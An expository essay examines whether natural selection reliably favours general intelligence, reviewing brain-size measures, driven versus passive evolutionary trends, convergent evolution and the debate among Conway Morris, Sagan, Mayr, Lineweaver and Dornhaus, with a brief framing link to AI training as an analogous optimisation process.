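# Does Natural Selection Reliably Favour General Intelligence? The Evolutionary Evidence and Its Use in Arguments About AI

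## What it would mean for evolution to favour intelligence

Through natural selection, inherited traits spread because the organisms carrying them leave more offspring. Selection has produced animals that learn and solve problems, including one species that builds computers, but biologists disagree about whether it tends to produce such creatures or did so by chance. The question matters in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) because evolution is the best precedent available. Training an AI system resembles selection in one respect: both make many small changes and keep what does better on some criterion, without anyone specifying how the result should work inside. If selection has repeatedly produced general problem-solvers, training might tend to produce them too. The precedent is much weaker if selection did so only once, by luck.

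### What "intelligence" and "favour" cover

Some of the disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. People use the word for at least three abilities, and they often cite evidence about one in arguments about another.

Flexible learning is the ability to change behaviour in response to experience, as when a bee learns which colour of flower holds nectar. General intelligence is the ability to solve many unlike problems, including new ones, with shared mental machinery rather than a separate skill for each. An animal could be an excellent learner without general intelligence. A bird, for example, might remember hundreds of places where it hid seeds but be very poor at everything else. Technological intelligence is the human kind of intelligence, able to build complex technology and sustain cumulative culture, in which each generation adds to what it learned from the one before.

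Technological intelligence presumably requires general intelligence, which requires flexible learning, but neither requirement holds in reverse. Selection could favour learning almost everywhere, general intelligence in a few ways of life, and technological intelligence almost nowhere. So whether evolution favours intelligence and whether it favours human-level intelligence are separate questions and may well have different answers.

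Within one population at one time, selection favours intelligence if the cleverer animals leave more offspring. This has almost certainly happened, including in human ancestry. The stronger claim, and the one that would carry over to AI, is that selection favours intelligence reliably, meaning that across many lineages (lines of descent) with different ways of life, intelligence increases more often than it decreases. The theory of natural selection doesn't guarantee this. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, in *The Evolution of Life on the Earth* (1994), described selection as a principle of local adaptation with no general direction, and pointed to parasites, many of which have done very well by becoming simpler.

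### Brain size as a stand-in

Most of the evidence about intelligence over millions of years is evidence about brain size, because researchers can't test extinct animals but can estimate how large their brains were from the cavities inside fossil skulls. Even among living animals, researchers have measured the brains of far more species than they have tested in comparable ways.

Brain size alone is a poor guide to intelligence, because large bodies need large brains to run them. Elephants and whales have much bigger brains than humans, but *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* notes that they devote more of their brain tissue to bodily functions. Dividing brain mass by body mass overcorrects for body size. By that measure, a mouse roughly equals a human, and some ants, whose brains make up nearly 15% of their body mass, have a higher ratio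 than either.

Biologists therefore mostly work with relative brain size, which is brain mass compared with the brain mass one would expect in an animal of that body mass. The best-known measure is the encephalization quotient, or EQ, which the brain researcher Harry Jerison developed. *Indices of comparative cognition* gives the formula, with both masses in grams:

EQ = brain mass ÷ (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))

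The denominator is the expected brain mass. Its exponent is two-thirds because a body's surface area grows as the two-thirds power of its volume. An EQ of 1 means a brain of about the size expected in a mammal of that weight. For a 65 kg human, 65,000 to the power two-thirds is about 1,617, which gives an expected brain mass of about 194 g. A human of that weight with a 1,350 g brain therefore has an EQ of 1,350 ÷ 194, or about 7. *Modified formulas for calculation of encephalization* lists somewhat higher human values, 7.3 to 7.7, along with 2.2 to 2.5 for chimpanzees, 2.3 for the Asian elephant, 1.4 to 1.7 for gorillas, 1.2 for dogs and 0.6 for pigs and sheep.

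According to *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans*, the measure is based on the idea that a given mass of body needs a given mass of brain for general upkeep, such as regulating temperature, and that any brain mass above this is spare capacity for processing information. There are several reasons to be wary of this assumption.

The most serious problem for evolutionary purposes is that the EQ depends on both brain size and body size, so a change in either can alter it. If the brain stayed at 1,350 g while the body shrank from 65 kg to 50 kg, the EQ would rise from 7.0 to 8.3. At 32.5 kg, half the original body mass, it would reach 11. A lineage whose bodies shrank, perhaps because food was scarce, would therefore show a rising EQ even if selection had never acted on its brain. *Controlling for body size leads to inferential biases in the biological sciences*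 found that most of the studies it reviewed inferred selection on relative brain size without considering selection on body size as an alternative.

*Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands* compared island birds with their closest mainland relatives in 110 pairings and found that the island birds had larger brains relative to their body size. Small species also tend to grow on islands and large ones to shrink, which could have skewed the comparison, but the difference in brain size was largely independent of the difference in body size.

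It is also unclear how well relative brain size tracks ability. EQ ranks capuchin monkeys above gorillas, but their cognitive abilities suggest the opposite order. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* reports that among primates, brain volume alone predicts cognitive ability better than measures that adjust for body size. It also gives reasons to adjust, one being that larger animals need bigger neurons and longer connections, which leaves fewer neurons in each gram of brain. Counting neurons might settle some of this, but fossils do not preserve them.

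EQ also depends on which curve is used to predict brain size from body size. *The impact of locomotion on the brain evolution of squirrels* compares Jerison's equation, which has an exponent of 0.67, with one fitted to squirrels and their relatives with allowance for shared ancestry, which has an exponent of 0.57. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* treats the EQ method as fatally flawed, partly because of a general concern that different mechanisms may lie behind the same statistical relationship in distantly related groups. There may also be little variation left to study after accounting for body size, which alone explains more than 90% of the variation in primate brain size, according to *Whatever you want*, whose subtitle calls inconsistent results "the rule, not the exception" in this field.

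Brain size is still useful evidence. A large, sustained rise in relative brain size, in animals whose bodies were not shrinking, is reasonable evidence that a larger brain gave some advantage that outweighed its drawbacks, but weaker evidence that this advantage was general intelligence.

### A trend without a push

A rise in average brain size or intelligence within a clade (an ancestor with all its descendants) would not necessarily mean that selection was pushing it up. Gould argued this about the complexity of life as a whole. Life began, for chemical and physical reasons, at about the lowest complexity a living thing can have, which Gould called the "left wall". Variation could therefore spread only upwards. More complex organisms occasionally evolved, extending the upper tail, but the most common form of life was bacterial 3.5 billion years ago and still is.

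The underlying idea is a random walk beside a wall. The usual illustration is a drunkard who leaves a bar and staggers at random, as often towards the building as towards the road. He cannot pass through the building's wall, so he eventually ends up in the gutter, even though he never preferred that direction.

A small calculation shows how strong the effect is. Let 1,024 lineages start with a score of 0. At each step every lineage moves up or down by one unit with equal chance, except that a lineage at 0 stays put if it would have gone down. After ten steps the expected numbers are:

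| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lineages | 252 | 210 | 210 | 120 | 120 | 45 | 45 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The mean has risen from 0 to about 2.1 and the maximum from 0 to 10, although no step was biased. The most common score is still 0. The lineage at 10 has risen ten times in a row, and anyone who studied only that lineage would see a steady rise. The chance of such a run is one in 1,024, so 1,024 lineages would produce one on average.

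Suppose instead that the lineages start at a score of 20, well clear of the wall, and are pushed upwards, with a 60% chance of moving up at each step and a 40% chance of moving down. After ten steps the mean has risen by 2.0, almost the same as before, so the average alone doesn't show whether a push or a wall caused the rise. The difference becomes clear over longer periods, because a push adds a constant amount per step while a random walk spreads only with the square root of time. After a hundred steps the pushed lineages have gained 20 on average and the unbiased ones about 7.5. This difference is hard to use with the fossil record, because nobody knows the size of a step there.

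The biologist Daniel McShea (1996), in *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution*, calls these two patterns driven and passive. In a driven trend, the rise comes from a bias towards increase within most lineages of a group. In a passive trend, the average or maximum rises because unbiased change spreads away from a lower limit. McShea's own simulations also cancel any move across that limit, and they let lineages split and die out.

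Even if the trend is passive, strong selection could have caused every step in the table, favouring bigger brains in one lineage and smaller ones in the next, as long as the increases and decreases balance. A driven trend can also arise without selection favouring the trait for its own sake. McShea mentions an old proposal that complexity rises because adding a part disrupts a working organism less than removing one. That would produce a driven trend even if complex organisms had no advantage over simple ones.

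The distinction between driven and passive trends also bears on a common argument for the opposite view. In *Trends in the evolution of life, brains and intelligence*, Rospars (2013) holds that measurements of size, organisation and brains give reliable evidence that evolutionary trends are real and general, and concludes that there is no compelling case that intelligence is vanishingly rare on planets with life. The trends may well be real, and Gould accepted that the most complex creatures had become more complex over time. But the implications of a trend for the future, or for other planets, depend on whether it is driven or passive. If it is driven, most lineages should keep gaining intelligence, whereas if it is passive, a lineage well above the wall is as likely to lose intelligence as to gain it.

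### Telling the two apart

McShea proposed three tests in 1994. None of them is conclusive alone, and they demand different amounts of data.

The simplest test is whether the group's minimum rises. If a push acts on the whole group, its lowest members should rise along with the rest, so a rising minimum in a group that is gaining species suggests a driven trend. McShea gives the example of arthropods, whose minimum number of leg types rose for a time. A minimum that stays put is much weaker evidence against a driven trend. If lineages that start at the wall are given the 60:40 push, about 120 of the 1,024 are still at 0 after ten steps. So the survival of bacteria and brainless animals does not show that brains had no general advantage. The test is also unreliable when a group is losing species, because extinction alone can raise the minimum by removing the lowest members.

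Another test examines a subgroup that lives far from the wall. In a passive trend, the whole group has a long upper tail only because of the wall. A subgroup founded by the lineage at 10 can move freely both ways, so after ten steps its scores form a symmetrical hump centred on 10. If the subgroup has the same long upper tail as the whole group, something other than the wall must be causing it. The test is convenient because it needs species from only one moment in time and no record of their ancestry. However, it can miss a push. A constant 60:40 bias would move the subgroup's average from 10 to 12 but leave its shape almost symmetrical, so a subgroup without a tail is only mild evidence for a passive trend.

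The strongest test compares ancestors with their descendants and counts how often the descendant scores higher. In a driven trend increases should outnumber decreases, and in a passive one they should be about equal. The choice of ancestor matters because, as *Evolutionary Trends* points out, descendants of a species near the wall will probably score higher than it did under either kind of trend. In the worked example, half of the 252 lineages at 0 go up at the next step and none go down, which looks like a driven trend, but of the 120 lineages at 4, half go up and half go down. McShea ran this comparison on the complexity of mammal backbones and found no bias. The minimum among vertebrates had also stayed roughly level, so the trend looked passive.

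Fossils seldom preserve both an identifiable ancestor and its descendant, so researchers usually have to settle for comparing earlier and later members of the same group, or reconstruct ancestors from a family tree. The sample also has to be unbiased. A list of lineages that became brainier, however long, doesn't establish an overall direction unless researchers have looked equally hard for lineages that became less brainy. If they measure relative brain size, the increases may also be due to shrinking bodies.

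Even a clear result applies only at the scale studied. *Evolutionary Trends* describes how a group can show a passive trend overall while each of its branches is driven, some upwards and some downwards, and how the reverse can occur. *Quantifying Passive and Driven Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends* (Wang, 2001) presents a way to split a trend into driven and passive portions, and applies it to the size of fossil rodents and the muscles of brachiopods, which are shelled sea animals. It would not be surprising if trends in brains were also a mix of driven and passive.

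### Counting independent origins

Another way to judge whether selection favours a trait is to count how often it evolved. Convergent evolution is the independent evolution of a similar trait in lineages whose common ancestor lacked it. Powered flight is the standard example. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats each evolved it from ancestors that could not fly, so it counts as four trials with the same outcome. All of the roughly 1,400 species of bat fly, but they inherited flight from one ancestor, so together they count as one trial.

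Intelligence works the same way. If chimpanzees and gorillas both solve a puzzle, they may have inherited the ability from their common ancestor. If a chimpanzee and a crow both solve it, and their common ancestor could not have, the ability evolved twice. It is hard to establish what the ancestor could do, because behaviour leaves few fossils and biologists have to infer an extinct animal's abilities from its living descendants and the shape of its skull.

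Several origins of a trait are good evidence that it is within reach and did not depend on a single freak event. They are weaker evidence of a push towards it than they first appear. In the worked example, 112 of the 1,024 lineages rise from 0 to a score of 5 or more without any push. A count of successes also means little without an estimate of the number of attempts. Four origins among five suitable lineages would suggest a strong tendency, and four among five thousand a weak one. Stronger evidence of a push would be intelligence repeatedly appearing in lineages that faced similar problems and repeatedly failing to appear in those that did not, because an unbiased walk gives no reason to expect that pattern.

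Independence is also a matter of degree. Frozen Evolution's *Evolutionary constraints* distinguishes convergence in a strict sense, where unrelated organisms reach a similar form by different routes, from parallelism, where the same inherited constraints steer both lineages along a similar path. Two mammals that separately evolve large brains start with much the same brain plan and ways of growing it, so they count as less than two independent trials. An octopus and a mammal share far less, but both descend from animals that already had nerve cells. Their separate origins of intelligence are evidence about how often animals with neurons become intelligent, but leave open how often life evolves neurons.

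## Three answers: selection favours it, chance spread it, or it happened once

Biologists who agree about which animals are intelligent can still disagree about why. Some think selection favours intelligence and has therefore produced it many times. Others think a few lineages reached high intelligence by chance, starting from ancestors that had close to the minimum possible. A third group thinks human intelligence came from a long series of accidents that would not happen again.

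Much of the argument has been about life on other planets, because anyone who thinks selection favours intelligence should expect to find it elsewhere. This has affected what people mean by "intelligence". Astronomers working on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) listen for radio signals from other civilisations, so they define an intelligent species as one that can build a radio telescope. Crows and dolphins don't have this kind of technological intelligence.

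### Selection favours it

The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris has argued for more than twenty years, including in his book *Life's Solution: Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe* (2003), that something like a human was bound to evolve. He thinks there are few good solutions to the problems living things face, so distantly related lineages repeatedly evolve the same ones. His standard example is the camera eye, in which a lens projects an image onto a retina. Vertebrates and octopuses both have one, although their common ancestor had at most a simple eye-spot. *The Paradoxes of Evolutionary Convergence* (Conway Morris, 2022) gives other examples that have evolved scores of times, including a variant of photosynthesis and seed harvesting by ants.

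One difficulty is that some steps on the way to humans seem to have happened only once. All animals, plants and fungi consist of complex cells with a nucleus, and biologists commonly suppose that such cells arose a single time, through a peculiar coincidence. Without that coincidence, there might be only bacteria. Conway Morris replies that evolution rarely needs new parts, because it reuses old ones. Simpler cells already had proteins essential to the internal skeleton of complex cells. The proteins in the lenses of eyes first evolved in microorganisms, which used them for something else, and many of the steps towards a nervous system took place in single-celled organisms. Some parts also have substitutes. Insects detect smells with a protein that has almost the same structure as the one other animals use but evolved separately, so the absence of one part need not prevent later steps.

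Conway Morris takes a similar view of mass extinctions. Mammals were already diversifying, and the ancestors of primates had already appeared, before the asteroid strike 66 million years ago that wiped out the dinosaurs and is usually credited with mammals' success. If the asteroid had missed, he argues, the planet's later cooling would have favoured warm-blooded animals over reptiles, and primates or something like them would eventually have started making tools. He estimates that a mass extinction only makes the same changes happen about 50 million years sooner.

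This is a good answer to the claim that any mishap would have derailed evolution, but it is less convincing as an argument about humans. A supply of ready-made parts makes a brain easier to evolve, but it doesn't show how often animals with brains go on to develop technology. As far as anyone knows, the human mind evolved only once, whereas camera eyes evolved several times. Why Evolution Is True's *Does evolutionary convergence prove God* (2011), a biologist's reply to Conway Morris, compares human intelligence to feathers and elephants' trunks, which also evolved only once.

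The best evidence for his view therefore comes from other clever animals. In the lecture *Eyes to See, Brains to Think*, Conway Morris cites social play, song and tool-making in birds, especially crows, as signs that evolution inevitably produces sentience. In *The Runes of Evolution* (2015), he calls the differences separating humans from apes, crows, dolphins and perhaps octopuses "paper thin" (quoted in Open Letters Monthly's *Book Review*).

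The astronomer Carl Sagan reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in a 1995 exchange with the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr, reprinted in *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (1996). Sagan expected other planets to have "the functional equivalent of humans", meaning any creatures able to build and operate radio telescopes, whatever their shape or chemistry. Each route to such a creature may be very unlikely, but there may be many routes. If there were 1,000 independent routes, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63%. With only ten such routes it would be 1%. A kind of outcome can therefore be likely even when every route to it is unlikely, but nobody knows how many routes lead to intelligence, so this doesn't show that intelligence is likely.

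Sagan also thought that selection favours intelligence. "Other things being equal, it is better to be smart than to be stupid," he wrote, and he saw an overall trend towards intelligence in the fossil record. He imagined that a planet's chance of having produced a technical civilisation is very low at first, about 50% after 5 billion years and perhaps close to 100% after 10 billion. Earth took 4.6 billion years. These figures are a guess based on one planet, and "other things being equal" is a large assumption because brains use so much energy.

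If selection keeps favouring intelligence, something must keep making more of it useful. The usual explanation is an arms race, in which each side's improvement makes the other side's problem harder. If foxes get better at predicting where rabbits will run, selection favours rabbits that are harder to predict, and then foxes that are better still. By contrast, once a species is good at a fixed task, such as opening one kind of nut, extra intelligence brings little further gain. Competition within a species could drive an even faster race, since an ape that outwits its neighbours leaves cleverer offspring, who then have to outwit one another. *Paleontological Tests* (Lineweaver, 2007) reports that Frank Drake, the radio astronomer who ran the first search for alien signals in 1960, thought mass extinctions also favoured intelligence. In his view, animals with better brains were better able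 to save themselves when their surroundings suddenly changed.

Arms races happen, but they need not involve brains. Rabbits can respond to cleverer foxes by running faster or having more young. The evidence on social rivalry is mixed too. Primates that live in larger groups seem to have a larger cortex, but the behavioural ecologist Anna Dornhaus points out that group size and social complexity predict cognition poorly in carnivores, birds and insects. *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not “Intelligent”* (Dornhaus, 2026) treats the whole idea as unsettled.

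Conway Morris no longer stresses how thin the differences between humans and other animals are. In his 2022 paper, he still thinks that something like a human was inevitable, but he also describes a "cognitive gulf" between humans and all other animals, which he thinks research has made look deeper. For example, crows can learn to drop stones into a tube of water to raise floating food within reach, which looks like an understanding of cause and effect. But when experimenters use several tubes and hide a connection between two of them under the floor, a child quickly finds out which arrangement works, while crows need laborious trial and error. He also says that no animal outside the laboratory uses one tool to make another, and that animals never teach.

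Some of this is disputable. Dornhaus cites studies reporting teaching in ants and analogical reasoning in bees, and says that attempts to define human uniqueness by a single skill have repeatedly failed. Conway Morris has himself allowed a possible exception on teaching. According to the Faraday Institute's *Why do we do these crazy things*, a summary of one of his talks, ants may be the one case of genuine teaching in animals.

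The gulf is also a problem for his own argument. To count as several independent approaches to the human mind, crows and apes would have to be nearly human. If they cannot reason about causes at all, they are evidence of convergence on something else, and the step from there to humans has still happened only once. Smithsonian magazine's *Are Humans Freaks of Nature?* raised the question, after one of his talks, of why no octopus, dinosaur or dolphin had crossed the gap in the millions of extra years available to them. Conway Morris, who describes himself as a Christian and a "fully signed-up supernaturalist", looks for the answer partly outside biology. He suggests that the universe may not be purely material, which evidence about brains could not easily confirm or refute.

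### Chance spread it

Stephen Jay Gould's argument about the left wall, which he set out at book length in *Full House* (1996), applies to intelligence as well as to complexity. Salon's *Stephen Jay Gould* (1996) describes his graph as placing humans in the right tail of the distribution rather than at the top of a ladder.

In *Full House*, Gould conceded that the most complex species may tend to grow more complex. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), he had not even accepted that complexity had tended to grow, according to Beliefnet's *The Accidental Creationist* (2002), whose author had traded criticism with Gould for years.

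Contingency gave Gould a separate reason to think humans unlikely. He wrote in Scientific American that history depends too much on long chains of unpredictable earlier events for anyone to derive its results from general laws. The argument about the wall gives a reason to expect that some species will be in the right tail, but contingency makes it hard to predict which ones or what they will be like.

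Marc Bogonovich develops this point in *Intelligence's Likelihood and Evolutionary Time Frame* (2011). He uses the term "diffusion hypothesis" for the idea that brain sizes spread upwards through unbiased change, and argues that even a passive trend could make an intelligent species nearly certain.

The earlier example of 1,024 lineages wandering beside a wall shows how this can happen. After ten steps, on average only one lineage has a score of 10. After a hundred steps, about 327 have a score of 10 or more. Suppose technological intelligence requires a score of 30. After a hundred steps, any particular lineage has only about a 1 in 377 chance of scoring at least 30, but there is a 93% chance that at least one of the 1,024 does.

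So in a passive trend, no individual lineage is expected to rise, but it can still be likely that some lineage reaches a given level. That chance depends on how far away the level is, how many lineages there are and how long they have. It is very sensitive to the distance. If technological intelligence required a score of 50 instead of 30, the chance that at least one lineage would be there after a hundred steps would fall from 93% to about 1 in 2,600. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the real case.

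The example also assumes that a high score is no harder to sustain than a low one. Large brains need a lot of food and take a long time to grow. If these demands tend to pull large-brained lineages back towards some moderate size, far fewer lineages would reach very high scores than a random walk suggests, and a technological species might again be very unlikely.

### It happened once

The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson argued the opposite in "The Nonprevalence of Humanoids" (1964). According to Conway Morris (2003), in *The non-prevalence of humanoids?*, Simpson thought habitable planets scarce and life scarcer, but allowed that in so large a universe a considerable number of planets must still have life. He doubted that this life would evolve into anything like humans. "If the causal chain had been different, Homo sapiens would not exist," he wrote (quoted on daviddarling.info),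 and he called the search for other such beings a gamble "at the most adverse odds with history".

This is hard to dispute as a claim about the species *Homo sapiens*. Lineweaver, an astronomer who shares Simpson's conclusion, adds that no extinct species has ever evolved again. But the octopus's eye also came at the end of a long causal chain, and camera eyes evolved more than once. An ability could therefore evolve again in a different species. Sagan wrote about functional equivalents in reply to this kind of argument, and answering him requires evidence about the ability itself.

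Mayr tried to provide it by counting species. He assumed that there are 30 million living species and that a species lasts about 100,000 years on average, and guessed that perhaps 50 billion had existed since life began. At those rates, 50 billion species would take only about 170 million years to accumulate, so his guess allows for much lower diversity during most of Earth's history. Only one of those species had founded a civilisation. Mayr also traced the human lineage. Of the 60 to 80 major groups of animals that branched off early on, only the chordates, which include the vertebrates, led to what he called genuine intelligence. Among vertebrates, only the mammals led to high intelligence, and only one of the roughly 24 mammal orders did so.

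Any trait that evolved once, such as the elephant's trunk, will be found in only one phylum, one class and one order. The levels in the descent through the tree are therefore not separate evidence, because each repeats the fact that the trait evolved once.

The count has a similar problem. Lineweaver puts the number of species that have ever lived at about 100 million, and Dornhaus uses 10 million as a rough number of chances. Across all the estimates, the denominator varies by a factor of 5,000. None of them counts independent chances to evolve intelligence, because closely related species share most of their history and some species, such as oaks, were never plausible candidates. A better denominator would be the number of separate lineages that had the nervous system, body and way of life from which technological intelligence could plausibly develop. There might be a few dozen of these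 or a few thousand, and one success would mean something different in each case.

Sagan objected that Mayr was choosing when to extrapolate. If one example of a living planet is enough to generalise from, then every inhabited planet we know has produced a technological species, and Earth did so with another 5 billion years left. If one example is too few, the figure of one in 50 billion is no use either. "It seems to me he cannot have it both ways," Sagan wrote. The objection is fair, but it weakens Sagan's own estimate at least as much. Mayr can count Earth's separate lineages as several trials of a sort, while Sagan has only one planet, and nobody would be here to discuss it if it had not produced intelligent life.

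Another of his replies, a weaker one, was that bacteria and other single-celled organisms had "evolved smartness", because they were our ancestors. Lineweaver answers that Mayr meant the lines that split from ours and stayed single-celled. By Lineweaver's figures, bacteria have evolved separately for about 3 billion years without producing high intelligence.

Mayr's most useful contribution may be his explanation of why high intelligence is rare. He noted that selection has produced eyes and bioluminescence scores of times, so if it has produced high intelligence only once, either selection doesn't favour high intelligence or high intelligence is extraordinarily difficult to acquire. If it is difficult to acquire, many lineages might be under pressure to become more intelligent but unable to respond. Mayr thought human ancestors needed an unusual combination of circumstances. He cites a proposal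 that mothers had to leave the trees completely before their arms were free to carry babies whose brains were still growing. Even so, the large human brain appeared only in the last 6% of the time since the human and chimpanzee lines separated.

Mayr also accepted that ravens, parrots, porpoises, monkeys and carnivores have some intelligence, but denied that they had enough to found a civilisation. He and Sagan may not have disagreed much on the narrower question of whether animal intelligence has risen more than once.

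### Looking back from an unusual trait

Lineweaver disputes the evidence for an upward trend more directly. A well-known chart by Harry Jerison shows relative brain size in groups of vertebrates over the past 200 million years, with a line that climbs to humans. Lineweaver objects that humans chose to plot brain size because humans are extreme in that trait. The ancestors of any species with an extreme trait usually have less of it the further back one looks, so we should expect the line to rise.

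He illustrates this with elephants. If elephants drew the chart, they might plot a "nasalization quotient", the length of the nose divided by the length of the body, and would find a steady increase ending in themselves. Most other lineages would show no such increase. The human line would be equally misleading about smell, because the parts of the human brain that handle it are unusually small. Someone tracing that line back would find a trend towards shrinkage and might wrongly take it for a general tendency.

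This argument seems right, and it rules out the human line as evidence of a general trend. But it doesn't apply to the other rising lines on Jerison's chart. Birds, dolphins, and the hoofed mammals and carnivores all gained relative brain size after they split from the human line, and nobody chose them for being our ancestors. Lineweaver says the vast majority of species stayed where they were, but the chart doesn't show variation within groups, so a group with a flat line could still have had many increases and decreases.

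He answers the case of birds and dolphins differently, arguing that their gains were not independent of ours. Animals that evolved eyes separately, for example, had been separate for about 500 million years after sharing about 3,500 million years of ancestry, so they were independent for only about 12% of their history. They had the same genes for building a head and the same light-sensitive proteins. Dolphins and humans likewise inherited the same basic brain and the same genetic "toggle switches" for altering it, so some similar results were to be expected.

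Lineweaver has a strong point about aliens, who would share none of these switches, but a weaker one about whether selection among animals favours larger brains. Shared switches help to explain how brains could grow in both lineages, but not why they grew when the same switches could presumably have made them smaller.

He also doubts that a large brain leads to technology. Dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years, and the octopus line has been evolving separately from ours for about 600 million, but neither has built a radio telescope. He acknowledges that animals that live underwater and have no hands may have little use for one. These cases are good evidence that intelligence alone is not enough to produce technology, but weaker evidence about how often intelligence evolves.

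Four groups of animals have evolved powered flight, although nothing could fly 2 billion years ago. Lineweaver's observation that the supposed "intelligence niche" was also empty then is therefore weak evidence against such a niche.

### The isolated continents

Lineweaver's other main argument is that if human-like intelligence were so useful, there should be many independent examples of it, including on continents that were cut off from one another. *E.T. not likely to have human-like intelligence* (2008) reports that he made the same point in an address that year. Australia, South America, Madagascar and New Zealand were isolated for tens of millions of years, which makes them something like separate experiments. None of them produced a technological species, and humans arrived in all of them from elsewhere.

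But these places do have clever animals. New Zealand has the kea, a parrot that is good at mechanical puzzles. The crows of New Caledonia, a remote Pacific island, make tools. In South America, capuchin monkeys crack nuts with stones. Some of this intelligence may have evolved elsewhere, since the crows' ancestors must have flown in, and the capuchins' ancestors crossed from Africa more than 30 million years ago with a primate brain already in place. Still, isolation did not prevent intelligence from appearing or persisting. The argument shows only that technological intelligence did not evolve in these places, which barely weakens the case that being clever is generally an advantage.

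Even for technological intelligence, the argument depends on how quickly it evolves. Suppose there are five separate landmasses, counting Africa and Eurasia as one, and each has a constant chance of producing a technological species, with an average wait of 50 million years. The first such species would appear after about 10 million years, on average, and the second about 12.5 million years later. The chance that a second landmass would produce its own within 300,000 years of the first, roughly as long as humans have existed, is only about 2%. The first technological species would therefore nearly always find no others on the remaining landmasses, even if every landmass would eventually have produced one.

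If the average wait were 1 million years, the same chance would be about 70%, and the empty continents would be surprising. So Lineweaver's argument is strong evidence against the idea that technological intelligence evolves quickly wherever nothing prevents it, but only weak evidence that it doesn't evolve slowly and fairly reliably.

### Common cleverness and a peacock's tail

Dornhaus accepts part of each side's case. She expects problem-solving, learning and tool use to be common wherever there is complex life, because they are common on Earth and biologists can often explain when they are an advantage. Many cactus bees, for instance, feed from a single kind of cactus and can rely on inborn behaviour, while bumblebees visit many kinds of flower and have to learn how to handle them. She does not extend this expectation to human-like intelligence. She calculates that Earth went without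 it for 99.9987% of its history, dating its start to the earliest signs of modern levels of innovation, about 50,000 years ago.

She finds the usual explanations for it unsatisfactory. If intelligence helped human ancestors survive on the African savannah, it is unclear why the many other large mammals there did not evolve it. If primates were especially suited to clever social hunting, other primates should have evolved it too. Early humans also did not become more numerous as their brains grew, and they may have come close to dying out.

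Dornhaus thinks sexual selection fits the human brain better than any of the alternatives. In sexual selection, a trait spreads because it attracts mates or impresses rivals, whether or not it helps survival, as with the peacock's tail. Such traits can evolve quickly, become extreme, and differ greatly between close relatives, because it is largely arbitrary which trait mates come to prefer. If she is right, large gains in intelligence would be no more predictable than tails like a peacock's, even though selection caused them at every step.

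The idea is plausible, but the case for it rests mostly on ruling out the alternatives. Like those alternatives, it has trouble explaining why other primates, which also choose their mates, did not evolve human-level intelligence. The population argument is also doubtful. As Dornhaus herself explains, selection works on the reproduction of individuals, not the success of the species, so cleverer people could have left more children than their neighbours while the whole population shrank. Human men and women are also about equally intelligent, whereas only male peafowl have the showy tail, so a defender has to suppose that both sexes were choosing or that intelligence developed in both for some other reason. Finally, Dornhaus asks that a scientific explanation predict how intelligent unstudied species will be, which is hard to do with a process that picks traits arbitrarily.

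### Where the positions part

In their simplest forms, the three positions lead to different expectations:

| Question | Selection favours it | Chance spread it | It happened once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are lineages biased upwards? | Yes, gains outnumber losses | No, gains and losses balance | No, the human line was an exception |
| How many origins are independent? | Many, often under similar pressures | Several, with no clear pattern | One of the human kind, and shared ancestry explains much of the rest |
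| Is what evolves general? | Often, since general ability helps with new problems | Either way | Usually not, since most animals need only particular skills |
| When does it pay? | In many ways of life | No more often than it costs | Rarely, above a modest level |
| Why is there one technological species? | Humans got there first | Humans are the far end of the tail | The step is very improbable |

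Few people in this debate hold any of these views without qualification. Mayr accepted that modest intelligence evolved several times, and Conway Morris accepts that there is a gulf only humans have crossed. One could consistently think that selection often makes animals cleverer, that chance carried a few lineages much further than the rest, and that the last step to technology needed an accident.

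These debates give the least attention to whether animal intelligence is general. Dornhaus describes how reed warblers can pick out a cuckoo's egg that is almost identical to their own, but will raise a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like theirs. If most animal intelligence is this specialised, even many independent origins of clever behaviour would not show that selection favours general intelligence.

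All sides cite human uniqueness more often than any other fact, but it may be the least useful one for choosing between the three answers. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) questions how unique human intelligence is, given tool use in crows and other animals, and raises the possibility that one species with human-like intelligence prevents another from lasting alongside it. If so, a planet could end up with only one technological species whether such intelligence evolves there easily or almost never.

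## Has selection made brains larger over time?

In 1868 the French palaeontologist Édouard Lartet reported that fossil mammals had smaller brains than their living relatives, and six years later Othniel Marsh reported much the same in America. Their observation became the Marsh-Lartet rule, which holds that relative brain size has risen throughout the history of mammals. If the rule were true, it would be the best evidence for the overall trend towards intelligence that Sagan saw in the fossil record, though it would not show whether the trend was driven or passive.

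### A curve instead of a line

Testing the rule requires an estimate of the brain size expected for a given body size. For about a century, biologists have assumed that expected brain mass is proportional to body mass raised to a fixed power, usually two-thirds or three-quarters. On logarithmic scales, this relationship is a straight line whose slope equals the power, and the encephalization quotient is based on such a line.

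Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, tested the assumption on 1,504 mammal species and found that the curve relating brain mass to body mass flattens as bodies get larger. The slope for the largest mammals is about 44% lower than for the smallest. For example, if the slope were 0.67 among the smallest, a tenfold increase in body mass would multiply expected brain mass by 4.7. Among the largest, the slope would be about 0.38, and the same increase would multiply expected brain mass by 2.4.

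Venditti and colleagues found that one curve for all mammals fitted the data much better than a separate line for each order, which is the usual way to handle such differences. Orders of large animals had seemed to follow their own, shallower lines because they sit on the flatter part of the curve.

Straight lines can therefore underestimate the relative brain size of very large animals. In *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025) give the example of the sperm whale. Its brain weighs about 7.8 kg, which is only 65% of the 12 kg that a straight line predicts, but 11% more than the roughly 7 kg that the curve predicts.

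This matters because mammals have tended to evolve larger bodies over time, a pattern known as Cope's rule. A lineage that grew from dog size to elephant size would fall below the straight line even if its brain stayed normal for its body size, and a biologist using that line would wrongly record a decline in relative brain size.

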